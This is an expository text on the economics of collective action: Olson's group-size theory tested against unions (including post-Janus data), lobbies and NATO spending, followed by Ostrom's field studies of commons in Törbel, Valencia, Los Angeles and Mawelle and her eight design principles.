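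Under the *weakest-link* rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If every family on a low island maintains the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest point. A family that lets its stretch decay floods itself along with its neighbours, so it doesn't benefit from free riding. It doesn't benefit from building higher than its lowest neighbour either. Families with the same means and tastes are therefore in an assurance game, in which they may all build to the best height or all stay low because each expects the others to. Group size still matters, because a larger group is more likely to include a family whose wall fails. If each family independently has a 98% chance of keeping its wall in repair, the whole wall holds 90% of the time with five families and 36% of the time with fifty. And if one family is too poor to build,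 the others have to pay for its stretch, so each is again tempted to leave the work to somebody else.

Under the *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, the first vaccine that works protects everybody, and a second adds little. Free riding is most tempting under this rule, because a member who expects another to succeed gains almost nothing by trying. The group may end up with no serious attempt, or with several that duplicate one another. But a larger group is more likely to include a member able and willing to do the job alone.

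Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is much milder under weakest link than under the sum rule, and worse under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play games under all three rules, moving in turn, and found the pattern the theory predicts. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

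### Repeated play

Olson's algebra describes a single decision, but neighbours and rival firms usually deal with each other repeatedly. The political theorists Michael Taylor and Russell Hardin (not the ecologist Garrett Hardin) argued that people who expect to meet again can cooperate on condition that the others do.

Suppose that each of *n* members has one dollar a round, to keep or to contribute, and that every dollar contributed pays *r* dollars to each member. Economists call *r* the marginal per-capita return; on the flooding lane it was 0.5. Everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and after that nobody ever contributes again. Let δ be the weight on the future, the value today of a dollar in the next round. A member who always contributes gets *nr* every round. One who cheats gets 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* once, and then one dollar a round for ever. Contributing is at least as good if

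*nr*/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (1 − *r*)/((*n* − 1)*r*)

For the four households on the lane, the threshold is one third. For five members with *r* = 0.3, it is 0.58. If the group grows to 20 and the benefits of each dollar are spread four times as thin, *r* falls to 0.075 and the threshold rises only to 0.65. The threshold never exceeds 0.67, however large the group becomes, if the benefits keep thinning in proportion to its size. If newcomers do not use up the good, *r* stays at 0.3 and the threshold for 20 members drops to 0.12, because a member who cheats now risks losing the contributions of 19 others. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, reached a similar result in a model that holds the amount of the good fixed. In that model, the weight that members need to place on the future falls towards zero as the group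 grows.

The formula assumes that everyone notices a single missing dollar. If the others notice it only with probability *q*, the condition becomes δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − *r*)/(*q*(*nr* − 1)), which gives the following thresholds.

| | Always noticed | Noticed half the time | Noticed one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5 members, *r* = 0.3** | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| **20 members, *r* = 0.075** | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

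Failing to detect half the lapses harms the group of five more than quadrupling its size does. Detecting defectors therefore matters more than group size itself, though it is often harder in a large group. Threatening permanent withdrawal is also risky, because an accidental lapse can trigger the collapse. If each member forgets to pay in one round out of a hundred, the chance of this happening in any round is 5% for a group of five and 18% for a group of 20.

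Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, added a small fixed cost of taking part to a model of firms lobbying repeatedly for a tariff, and found that cooperation must break down once the group is large enough. Cooperation could survive in large groups when members consumed the good directly, so Pecorino and Temimi counted the result as only partial support for Olson.

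### Who pays for the policing

The punisher loses nothing extra by withdrawing, since there is no point in contributing once the others have stopped, but withdrawal punishes the innocent along with the guilty. A fine on the one household that did not pay would be fairer, but somebody has to keep the accounts and confront the neighbour, and everyone on the lane benefits from that work whether or not they helped. Monitoring and punishing free riders is therefore itself a collective good, a difficulty known as the second-order dilemma. A rule that penalises people who fail to punish has the same problem, because somebody has to enforce that rule too. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied laboratory groups that could set up their own sanctioning institution, and found that members almost never managed it once the group grew from four people to eight or twelve.

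One reply is that some people make a living from making others contribute. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Oran Young argued in 1971 that a political entrepreneur will pay to organise a group if he can keep part of the gain, as salary, votes or office. Suppose a thousand farmers would each gain 50 dollars from a tariff that costs 6,000 dollars to win. An organiser who collects ten dollars from each farmer keeps 4,000 dollars after covering that cost, so he has a reason to chase late payers.

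This explains why somebody would bear the cost of organising, but not why the farmers would pay him, so he still needs one of Olson's selective incentives. The farmers also have to make sure that he spends the money on the tariff, and watching him is another job that each would rather leave to the others. The organiser can do more to lower the cost of taking part, which is what makes large groups fail in Pecorino and Temimi's models. Oliver and Marwell noted that a few committed people can pay for the mailings and arrange the march, so that everyone else needs only to return an envelope or turn up.

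### The strong and the weak version

In a review marking fifty years of Olson's book, Pecorino distinguished a strong form of the group-size paradox, in which larger groups provide less of the good or none, from a weak form, in which they fall further short of the best amount. The weak form holds in the standard case where contributions add up, as in Chamberlin's model, but not for identical members under the weakest-link rule. The strong form fails if sharing does not use up any of the good. Pecorino also rejected a popular argument for the strong form, which says that nobody gives because each member sees so many others already giving. He called it self-contradictory, since if nobody gives, there are no others already giving.

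But he stressed that even slight crowding can make a large difference. In his simulations, total provision began to fall once the group passed a certain size, and that size was not very large even when sharing barely depleted the good.

Much then depends on what lobbies win, and the modellers disagree about this. Esteban and Ray gave a 10% tariff as an example of a benefit that each producer enjoys in full, however many producers there are. Pecorino and Temimi assumed that firms have to share the gains from a tariff. Their assumption fits better when an industry of a given size is divided among more and smaller firms, because each firm then has less to sell at the protected price and gains less from the tariff. Esteban and Ray's assumption fits better when new firms add to the industry's sales without taking any from existing firms.

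## Unions, lobbies and alliances: the historical and statistical record

Olson's main test case was the trade union. When a union wins a pay rise, everyone it represents normally gets it, including workers who never joined, so on his theory a large union should last only if it can make people pay. Olson found that unions had tried to do this from the start. In 1667, carters in New York City apparently had a closed shop, a workplace that hires only union members. By 1805 the city's shoemakers forbade members to work for any master who employed a non-member. When Olson wrote, about 95% of unionised American workers were covered by agreements that made it difficult or impossible to stay out of the union.

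The order in which unions appeared also fits Olson's theory. The first were small local bodies of printers, shoemakers and builders, while the huge steel and car plants were among the last to organise. A small union could form voluntarily and then make membership compulsory as it grew. The few large unions that managed without compulsion tended to offer benefits in return for membership. Britain's Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851, paid sickness and retirement benefits, and the American railway brotherhoods insured men whom many commercial companies would not cover.

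Olson's statistics on union growth are weaker evidence. American union membership rose from 447,000 in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, while strikes for union recognition rose from 140 a year to 748. Membership rose by 55% in 1937, two years after the Wagner Act had expressly allowed the closed shop. But employment was growing in both periods, and the Wagner Act also required employers to bargain with any union that won a majority vote. Olson admitted in a footnote that growing membership might have caused the strikes over compulsory membership, rather than the reverse.

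### Voting for dues and skipping meetings

The sponsors of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 apparently expected workers to reject compulsory membership if they could vote in secret. The act therefore required a union to win votes from a majority of all eligible workers before it could have a union shop, where new employees must join. Unions won 660 of the 664 elections held in the first four months and 97% of those held over four years. Congress dropped the requirement in 1951.

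Yet in the union branches that researchers studied, often fewer than 5% of members came to meetings. In one district of the machinists' union, only 29% of members were satisfied with the attendance, which had collapsed when the union stopped fining absentees. The researchers thought these members inconsistent, since they could have fixed the problem by turning up.

Olson thought it rational for workers to skip union meetings yet vote for compulsory dues. Attending a meeting adds only one person to the audience, but a vote for compulsory dues helps to bind all of a worker's colleagues as well as himself. The households on the flooding lane would vote for compulsory contributions for the same reason.

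The ballots show that workers valued their unions, but they don't show how many would have kept paying if payment had been voluntary. Olson wrote that if workers responded to the profit motive as consumers and businessmen do, enforcing "right-to-work" laws, which ban compulsory payment, "would bring about the death of trade unions".

### *Janus v. AFSCME*

In June 2018 the US Supreme Court banned compulsory union fees in the public sector. Public employees could already refuse to join a union, but 22 states let unions charge non-members an "agency fee" for bargaining on their behalf. Mark Janus, who worked for the state of Illinois, objected to paying one, and the court ruled for him by five votes to four. The fee had usually been close to full dues, so workers had saved little by not joining. After the ruling they saved the full dues, and the union still had to represent them. Andrew Cuomo,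 then governor of New York, had said that losing the fees would "effectively end public labor unions", according to the Empire Center's *The Janus Effect*.

*By the Numbers* (DiSalvo 2022) compiles the unions' own federal reports. The members in this table include some retirees and, especially in the service employees' union, some private-sector workers.

| Union | Members, 2017 | Members, 2020 | Fee payers, 2017 | Fee payers, 2020 |
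|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Education Association | 2,987,077 | 2,975,106 | 87,864 | 0 |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,685,755 | 1,696,351 | 93,844 | 3,372 |
| Service Employees International Union | 2,023,859 | 1,855,380 | 104,901 | 5,965 |

Unions lost nearly all their fee payers but kept most of their members. Payroll records, which are more reliable than union reports, show a similar split. In *The Impact of Ending Mandatory Union Fees*, Bagchi (2026) used payroll records from 400 public employers in 21 states and found that the number of people paying had fallen by 8.9% to 13.4% by 2021. At least three-quarters of that fall came from fees that stopped automatically, so members who chose to leave made up no more than about 3% of those who had been paying. Teachers, police and firefighters mostly stayed, while membership among support staff fell by 13% to 18%. According to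 Bagchi's conference slides, *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus* (2026), about three-fifths of the total decline happened in the first year.

Some unions lost far more. In Washington State, 95.8% of the workers represented by AFSCME Council 28 paid it something in June 2018, but only 64.7% did in November 2021. For one Oregon union the share fell from 100% to 62.6%. The Freedom Foundation, a group hostile to public-sector unions, had campaigned in both states to tell workers how to leave. *The Janus Effect* (Skorup, 2023), from the free-market Mackinac Center, also reported a larger national decline, with 17.5% fewer payers at large public employers, and estimated that unions were losing about 720 million dollars a year. However, its 2018 count may include fee payers as well as members.

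Revenue fell at some unions but not others. The Manhattan Institute quoted an estimate that New York's public-sector unions lost almost $100 million of the nearly $1 billion they had collected each year. According to DiSalvo's figures, the National Education Association's revenue rose slightly between 2017 and 2019, while the American Federation of Teachers' revenue fell by about a quarter.

Union membership among public employees has fallen much less than Olson's forecast implies. In 2017, 34.4% of public employees told government surveyors that they belonged to a union. The share was 32.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026).

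Inertia explains part of this. Fee payers stopped paying automatically, while members who wanted to stop had to fill in a form, sometimes within a short annual window. People hired since the ruling are a better test, because they pay only if they sign up. Skorup found that roughly one in five of them declined membership, about the same rate as existing workers. The other four in five or so joined, although they could have had the same contract without paying.

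Olson's theory can account for some of them. Several states responded by letting unions reserve life insurance, dental cover and legal help for members, which are selective incentives of the kind he described. States also required new employees to meet a union representative during working hours. The American Bar Association's *Impact of Janus on the Labor Movement* gives much of the credit to unions' own preparations, such as AFSCME's programme of one-to-one conversations. A teacher who refuses to join may also have to explain herself to the colleagues she eats lunch with, so even a union of three million people can draw on small-group pressure.

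The effect may also be slow. *Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (2026), a Princeton thesis, compared affected states with states that had banned compulsory fees before 2002. Free riding hardly changed for five years and then rose by about three percentage points. The thesis also found that wages fell by 3%, whereas Bagchi found no effect on earnings. Older bans suggest larger losses in the long run. In Bloomberg Government's *Mass Exodus of Public Union Fee Payers After High Court Ruling*, Jeffrey Keefe, a researcher who advises unions, put unionisation among teachers about 24% lower in states that allowed bargaining but banned the fees. *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting* (Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd, 2022) also found that right-to-work laws reduce unionisation. Compulsory fees therefore make unions larger, but unions have survived eight years without them.

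### What doctors and farmers were buying

Lobbies have rarely been able to compel anyone to join, so Olson explained them with his by-product theory. His leading example was the American Medical Association. A doctor facing a malpractice suit needed other doctors to testify for him, and the local medical society could supply witnesses and affordable insurance. Members also received the association's journal and could attend its conferences. A doctor who fell out with the society could lose referrals, or even access to a hospital.

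The American Medical Association's later history supports Olson better than the evidence he had. Roger Collier reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2011 that membership had fallen from about 75% of American doctors in the early 1950s to roughly 15% of practicing doctors. By then doctors could get insurance, journals and conferences from commercial firms and specialist societies, although many also disliked the association's politics. Its lobby was still one of the best funded in Washington. The association owns the codes that American doctors use to bill insurers, and it earns several times as much from royalties as from dues.

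The American Farm Bureau Federation grew out of a government programme. From 1914 Congress paid for county agents to teach farmers better methods, and many states required farmers to form a local organisation, or farm bureau, before they could have an agent. Farmers joined these bureaus to get the agent's help, and in 1919 the bureaus created a national federation, which soon became a powerful lobby. Membership fell by more than half between 1921 and 1933, even though poor farm incomes gave farmers good reason to want a lobby. It recovered when New Deal farm programmes ran through the same county network, and later as state bureaus built up insurance companies and cooperatives whose benefits went to members. The federation now claims nearly six million members in a country with about 1.9 million farms, so many members presumably joined for benefits such as car insurance.

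Groups with nothing to sell have raised money from patrons instead, such as foundations, wealthy individuals and government agencies. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed more than 500 national associations in 1980 and found that nearly nine in ten citizens' groups had started with a patron's money. A patron who pays alone makes the group "privileged" in Olson's sense, but Olson had not expected so many causes to find one.

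### Do concentrated industries lobby more?

Olson's theory also implies that an industry with a few large firms should lobby more than one with many small firms. To test this, economists usually measure concentration by the four biggest firms' share of sales and compare it with campaign donations, lobbying expenses or tariffs.

Jan Potters and Randolph Sloof reviewed this literature in 1996 and found studies reporting positive effects, negative effects and no effect. In *The Determinants of Industry Political Activity, 1978–1986* (1994), Kevin Grier, Michael Munger and Brian Roberts found that donations rose with concentration up to a point and then fell. One likely reason for the fall is that, although concentration makes lobbying easier to organise, a handful of dominant firms can keep prices up without the government's help.

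A later study, Matilde Bombardini's *Firm heterogeneity and lobby participation* (2008), came closer to Olson's mechanism. Bombardini argued that only large firms gain enough from protection to cover the fixed cost of lobbying for it. In American data, industries with a larger share of firms above a given size lobbied more, which matches Olson's account of privileged groups.

*Competition and political organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2012) separated lobbying by individual firms from lobbying through trade associations. It found that firms in concentrated industries mostly lobbied alone, for protection of their own products, while firms in competitive industries lobbied together. If the collective good is a tariff for the whole industry, this is nearly the opposite of what Olson's argument suggests. It also means that heavy lobbying spending by a concentrated industry may not be evidence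 of collective action.

Lobbying spending fits the broader pattern that Olson set out to explain. Lee Drutman calculated in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) that large corporations and their associations spent $34 on lobbying for every $1 spent by unions and public-interest groups. But corporations have far more money, so the ratio cannot show how much of the gap comes from free riding.

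### NATO and the burden of defence

In 1966 Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser applied the theory to countries in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*. They treated deterrence as a collective good because NATO members regard an attack on one as an attack on all. In their model, each government chooses its own military spending, taking its allies' spending as given.

Suppose that a country with an income of 500 billion dollars allies itself with one of 100 billion, and that each wants total defence equal to 5% of the sum of its own income and its ally's defence spending. Alone, they would spend 25 billion and 5 billion. In alliance, the small country wants 5% of 125 billion, or 6.25 billion, but it already has the large country's 25 billion, so it spends nothing. The model predicts that big countries spend a larger *share* of their income on defence as well as a larger amount, an effect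 known as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on figures for 1964.

| Country | National product (billion dollars) | Defence as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569 | 9.0% |
| West Germany | 89 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79 | 7.0% |
| France | 73 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 44 | 4.1% |
| Canada | 38 | 4.4% |
| Netherlands | 15 | 4.9% |
| Belgium | 13 | 3.7% |
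| Denmark | 8 | 3.3% |
| Turkey | 7 | 5.8% |
| Norway | 6 | 3.9% |
| Greece | 4 | 4.2% |
| Portugal | 3 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

They ranked the countries on both columns and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49, which is significant at the usual 5% level in a one-sided test. Portugal, then fighting to keep its African colonies, is by far the largest exception, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.73.

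The simple model fits the same table poorly. Under the example's assumptions, every ally much smaller than the United States should have spent nothing, but most spent 3% to 7%. Olson and Zeckhauser explained this by arguing that countries also use their armies for their own purposes, as Portugal did. But this applies to the United States too, which had commitments in Asia as well as Europe and might have spent 9% even with no allies to protect.

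Todd Sandler and colleagues built these private benefits into the model. A nuclear threat against the Soviet Union protected every ally at once, but a division guarding Norway could not also guard Turkey, and a government could use its troops at home for disaster relief or against rebels. The larger the share of the benefits from its own forces that a country keeps to itself, the less it gains by leaving defence to others. In 1967 NATO moved from threatening massive nuclear retaliation to a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the link between size and burden had weakened after the change, as the revised model predicts. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014), in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found signs of the link again after 2004.

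At The Hague in June 2025, the NATO allies promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related items such as infrastructure and cyber security. Spain said it could meet its military obligations for much less. In NATO's estimates of August 2025, every ally with armed forces reached the older target of 2%, which only three had met in 2014. Poland spent the largest share, 4.5%, followed by Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Norway. All five border Russia and spent a larger share than the United States, which spent 3.2%. Distance from Russia now seems to matter more than the size of an ally's economy. Repeating the 1964 calculation on these estimates gives a rank correlation of only about 0.1 between economic size and the share spent on defence.

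American pressure may have mattered too. Olson doubted that small members would believe a large member's threat to provide less. Donald Trump repeatedly said he might not defend allies who underpaid, which amounted to a threat to restrict a collective good to contributors. But spending rose most steeply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the two causes are hard to separate.

### Movements without membership benefits

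For 381 days from December 1955, most Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses. They walked or shared cars, and some lost their jobs. When the Supreme Court's ruling ended segregation on the buses, those who had kept riding benefited as much as those who had walked. Nobody had offered the boycotters insurance or a journal as a reward for taking part, and on Olson's account such a large group should not have acted without some incentive of that kind.

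The political scientist Dennis Chong replied in *Collective Action and the Civil Rights Movement* (1991) that activists live among people whose good opinion they will need for years. They may lose friends and standing if they shirk, while taking part earns them respect and lets them enjoy a shared struggle. Many would therefore rather join than free ride, provided that enough others join and the cause has some hope of winning, which makes the movement an assurance game. It still needs a few people who will act whatever others do, but after that each success draws in more. The Montgomery boycott fits this account well, because churches already linked most of the boycotters and any neighbour could see who got on a bus.

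Solidarity and reputation can count as selective incentives, but using them freely as explanations risks making the theory fit any outcome. Researchers could attribute a march of thousands to solidarity and a low turnout to too little of it.

The reply is testable only if someone can measure the reward separately from the participation it is supposed to explain. This is possible for reputation. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the applications for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, to compare about 700 volunteers who went with about 240 who were accepted and then withdrew. The two groups were similarly committed to the cause, but those who went belonged to more organisations and had more close friends who were also going. Chong's account predicts this, although people with activist friends may differ in other ways.

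Before a Michigan primary in 2006, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got the letter and 29.7% among those who got nothing. A letter that only appealed to civic duty raised turnout by less than two points. The threat of exposure therefore works as a selective incentive, even among strangers. But it added about eight points, and almost 30% of people voted without any letter. They may have voted out of guilt, duty or habit. If a defender of Olson counts those motives as selective incentives too, no turnout figure could contradict the theory.

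The claim that protest is an assurance game failed a test in Hong Kong. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked more than a thousand university students whether they planned to join an annual pro-democracy march and how many of their fellow students they expected to go. They then told some of them how many were planning to. Students became less likely to march if they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that it would be lower. In that march, at least, students treated other people's efforts as a substitute for their own, as Olson would have expected, though some still went when they thought that few others would.

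## Ostrom's field cases and the eight design principles

Olson's evidence came mainly from unions, lobbies and alliances. Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared a pasture, a canal or a fishing ground and who would lose much of their living if they failed to cooperate. Her collection of case studies grew out of a National Academy of Sciences panel on common property, which she joined in 1985. Much of this research had appeared in obscure publications. Her colleagues at Indiana University soon listed nearly 1,000 case studies, and by 1989 the list was approaching 5,000.

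Ostrom's team kept a study only if its author had done extended fieldwork and had described the resource, the people who used it, the rules they followed and the results. The researchers recorded each case on a standard form so that they could compare, for example, a Japanese forest with a Spanish canal. For *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom picked the cases that gave the clearest information, and compared arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed or looked fragile. Each case involved a scarce, renewable resource within one country and 50 to 15,000 people who depended on it heavily. She likened herself to a biologist who studies a process in the simplest organism that shows it clearly. Because she did not choose the cases at random, they show that users can govern a commons themselves, but not how often users succeed.

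### Törbel's summer pastures

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting worked there in 1970 and 1971 and, according to Global Geneva's *Törbel*, drew on village records going back 350 years. Families own their fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but hold the high summer pasture, the forest and the irrigation channels in common.

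A 1517 regulation in Törbel barred citizens from sending more cows to the high pasture than they could feed through the winter. A household with hay for four cows could not buy ten in spring, fatten them on the common grass and sell them in autumn. Hardin's herder bore only a fraction of the harm from an extra animal, but a farmer in Törbel also had to grow a winter's hay for it on his own land. The rule tied the number of cows to the supply of hay, not to how much grazing the pasture could bear, so it protected the grass only if hay ran short first. Apparently it did, because the pasture has stayed productive for centuries.

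A local official, the *Gewalthaber*, could impose substantial fines on anyone who exceeded his quota, and kept half of the money. Cheating was difficult anyway, because hired herdsmen looked after all the cows together and counted them as soon as they arrived. Each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on the number of cows it had sent, so a farmer who hid a cow from the count would have received less cheese.

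The villagers voted on the statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to elect officials and discuss policy. Each owner had to help with work such as mending paths and rebuilding corrals after avalanches, usually in proportion to the number of cattle he owned. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no grazing rights unless the members admitted him. For timber, the forester marked the trees to be felled, and teams of households cut them and piled the logs into equal stacks. A lottery then decided who got which stack, so nobody gained by making one stack bigger.

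The villagers of Törbel had used common and private ownership side by side for at least five centuries, so Netting denied that common ownership was a relic from a time before private property. He thought it suited land that had low, unreliable yields and that people could use well only in large tracts. Törbel was not unusual. Tobias Haller and his co-authors report that corporations of Swiss commoners have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries.

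### Valencia's canals

Farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, have shared canals from the river Turia for at least 550 years and probably for close to 1,000. In 1435, 84 of them met in a monastery to approve written rules for two of the canals.

In an ordinary season, water passes down each channel from farm to farm in a fixed order. When it reaches a farmer's gate, he may take as much as his crops need, provided he does not waste any. If he is not ready to open the gate, he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the officials give priority to the crops in greatest need.

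A farmer who expects water soon will work near the canal, where he can watch the man ahead of him. He can also watch the ditch-riders, guards the farmers pay to patrol. The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must farm land there himself, and the ditch-riders answer to him. Every Thursday morning, the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. They question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The syndic of the canal where the dispute arose takes no part in the decision.

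The best evidence on fines comes from Castellón, a district with a very similar system, where the books for 1443 and 1486 survive. Officials imposed 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the charges, and farmers brought the rest. About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that the district's roughly 1,000 households each had about 25 chances to steal water in a year, or 25,000 in all, so the recorded rate of theft was 0.8%. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, the true rate would have been only about 3%.

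Yet the fines were a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much larger ones. A farmer whose crop was wilting could gain far more by stealing water, so fear of the fine cannot fully explain why so few did.

### The groundwater basins of Los Angeles

Nobody could date the origins of the Swiss and Spanish rules precisely enough to say who had proposed or paid for them. Ostrom could trace this history for the groundwater basins of Los Angeles, the subject of her dissertation. Cities, water companies and factories there were pumping so much water that seawater threatened to ruin whole basins near the coast.

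California law encouraged groundwater users to pump faster. People who owned land above a basin had first claim to its water, and companies and cities that used the water elsewhere could take only the surplus. But if those companies and cities kept pumping when there was no surplus, and the landowners didn't sue within five years, they acquired a stronger right than the landowners had. Since nobody knew how much water the basin held or how much others were taking, lawyers advised their clients to pump all they needed and defend their pumping later.

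In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much water as the other 30 or so users combined. It tried to negotiate a joint cut, failed, and in 1937 took the others to court. The court asked a state agency to study the basin. In 1943 the agency reported that the users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, but the basin could sustain only 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The users now all had the same figures, and they knew that if they could not agree, a judge would decide who lost water. Ostrom illustrated their position with round numbers, in acre-feet a year.

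| | Landowners | Companies and cities |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge sides with the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge sides with the companies and cities | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 8,800 | 13,200 |

Either side could lose 8,000 acre-feet in court. If all parties cut by the same percentage, the landowners would lose 3,200 acre-feet and the companies and cities 4,800. Within six months, all but two of the parties had signed an agreement based on equal percentage cuts. One of the two signed later. The court imposed the agreement on the other, a water company, which appealed and lost.

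Agreement was harder to reach in the West Basin, on the coast. The lawsuit there named about 500 parties, and those inland could keep pumping for years after salt water had spoiled their neighbours' wells. The users formed an association, which shared technical studies with all its members. The state agency recommended cutting pumping to 30,000 acre-feet a year. By 1952 users were pumping 90,000, and even supporters of a joint cut would not accept losing two-thirds. The association's engineers thought users could manage a cut of 25% to 30%. Its negotiators drafted an interim agreement that bound nobody until the holders of 80% of the water rights had signed, so no signatory risked cutting back alone. This condition addresses the fear that keeps players from cooperating in an assurance game. By November 1954 the holders of 82.5% had signed.

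The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign. Its officials thought a city's needs should come before those of industry, and by 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its share. It saved at least $100,000, while the water level beneath it sank and nearby users suffered. The association sent envoys and put Hawthorne's mayor on its executive committee, without success. Fear that Hawthorne would appeal also slowed work on a final settlement. In 1961 the court made that settlement binding on everyone, including those who had not signed. Hawthorne fought it through the appeal courts, lost and cut its pumping. The case had lasted 18 years and cost an estimated $3 million.

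Hawthorne would have had no reason to stop if the agreement had depended on consent alone. The users negotiated the terms themselves, but they needed a court that could bind a holdout. Public agencies also helped them measure the basin.

Since then, a court-appointed watermaster has published what every user pumps each year. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the company's activities, and the company soon complied.

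### Many centres of decision

The West Basin settlement still allowed users to pump about 64,000 acre-feet a year, roughly twice what the basin could sustain, so they also had to put water back. They helped draft a state law that allowed residents to create a new kind of water district, and in 1959 voters approved one for the West Basin and its larger neighbour, the Central Basin. The district taxes each acre-foot users pump and uses the money to replenish the basins. It buys water from other agencies and has relied on the county to inject some of it along the coast, where it forms a barrier against the sea. The watermaster measures the pumping, and the users' associations question the officials.

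This is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centres of decision make the rules, rather than one. Vincent Ostrom and the economist Charles Tiebout developed the idea to describe how cities and public agencies share the government of a metropolitan area. In the Los Angeles basins, it gave the district some protection against a monopoly. When its main supplier's 1966 price changes made replenishment water more expensive, the district arranged to buy reclaimed water from the county's sanitation districts. It also let one basin learn from another. Central Basin users hired engineers to study the basin before they sued, reached an interim agreement ten months after going to court and spent only about 450,000 dollars on the litigation. By 1985 West Basin water cost 236 dollars an acre-foot on average, including management, compared with an estimated 739 dollars if users had lost the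 basin and had to import and store water instead.

The same laws did not protect the basins along the Mojave River in neighbouring San Bernardino County. A single agency sued to settle water rights for the entire region as if its fifteen basins were one. The users had formed no associations where they could discuss the problem, and they disagreed about which areas were short of water. The agency suspended the lawsuit in 1974, and the overpumping continued.

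### How Mawelle kept its turns and lost its profits

In Mawelle, on the south coast of Sri Lanka, most fishers caught anchovies with beach seines, half-mile nets that a crew hauls in from the shore. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, and the best catches usually came at dawn. So the fishers kept the nets in a queue, which gave each owner a dawn haul on one side of the harbour and then on the other. Three men were murdered during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about the order of the queue.

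The queue did not limit the number of nets. With 20 nets and eight shares in each, a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the yearly catch. If he left it to two sons, each would get 1/320. But if one son kept the share and the other bought a share in a 21st net, each would get 1/168. The brothers would nearly double their combined income, and the other owners would each lose about 5% of theirs. A new net was like an extra cow on Hardin's pasture, because it took fish from the other nets and added few or none to the total catch.

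A 1933 law froze the number of nets at Mawelle at the 32 then in use, but some fishers persuaded national officials not to enforce it. By 1971 there were 100 nets, although 20 to 30 would have been enough. Each cost about three times a household's yearly income, and the average net was used only seven times that year. Mawelle's fishers had a fair system of turns that everyone monitored, but they lacked a way to keep out new nets, a forum where they could change their own rules, and officials who would back those rules.

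### The eight principles

The specific rules differed too much from place to place to explain why some arrangements lasted. Ostrom recalled in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that she therefore looked for broader regularities among those that did, and called these regularities design principles.

| Principle | What the lasting arrangements had in common |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. |
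| 2. Rules that fit | Limits on use suit local conditions and match what each user has to contribute. |
| 3. Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. |
| 4. Monitoring | The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with repetition and seriousness. |
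| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. |
| 7. Recognition | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. |
| 8. Nested enterprises | In larger systems, users organise all these tasks in several layers. |

The word "design" is misleading, because no villager had worked from such a list. In 1990 Ostrom called the principles "quite speculative" and would not claim that they were necessary for an arrangement to last. She had drawn them from the arrangements that survived, so those cases could not also serve as a test of them. The failures were a better test. None had more than three of the eight principles, and two Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, had none. But there were only a handful of failures, and Ostrom judged them herself. Later researchers tested the list on many more cases.

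Clear boundaries matter because people will not save fish or grass that a newcomer can take, as Mawelle shows. But a closed group can also ruin a resource, so it needs limits on use that suit local conditions. Alicante, also on Spain's Mediterranean coast, has a large dam, so its farmers can buy water at auction and know roughly how much they will get. Valencia had no such dam for most of its history, and its farmers take turns irrigating.

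Contributions also have to match benefits. In a federation of nine irrigation groups in the Philippines, the three that supplied 48% of the labour and materials received 55% of the water, and the three that supplied 22% received 20%. This comes close to Olson's condition for providing the best amount of a good, which is that each member's share of the cost equals his share of the benefit. The average member owed about 39 days a year of unpaid work that was often hard and sometimes dangerous, and attendance was about 94%.

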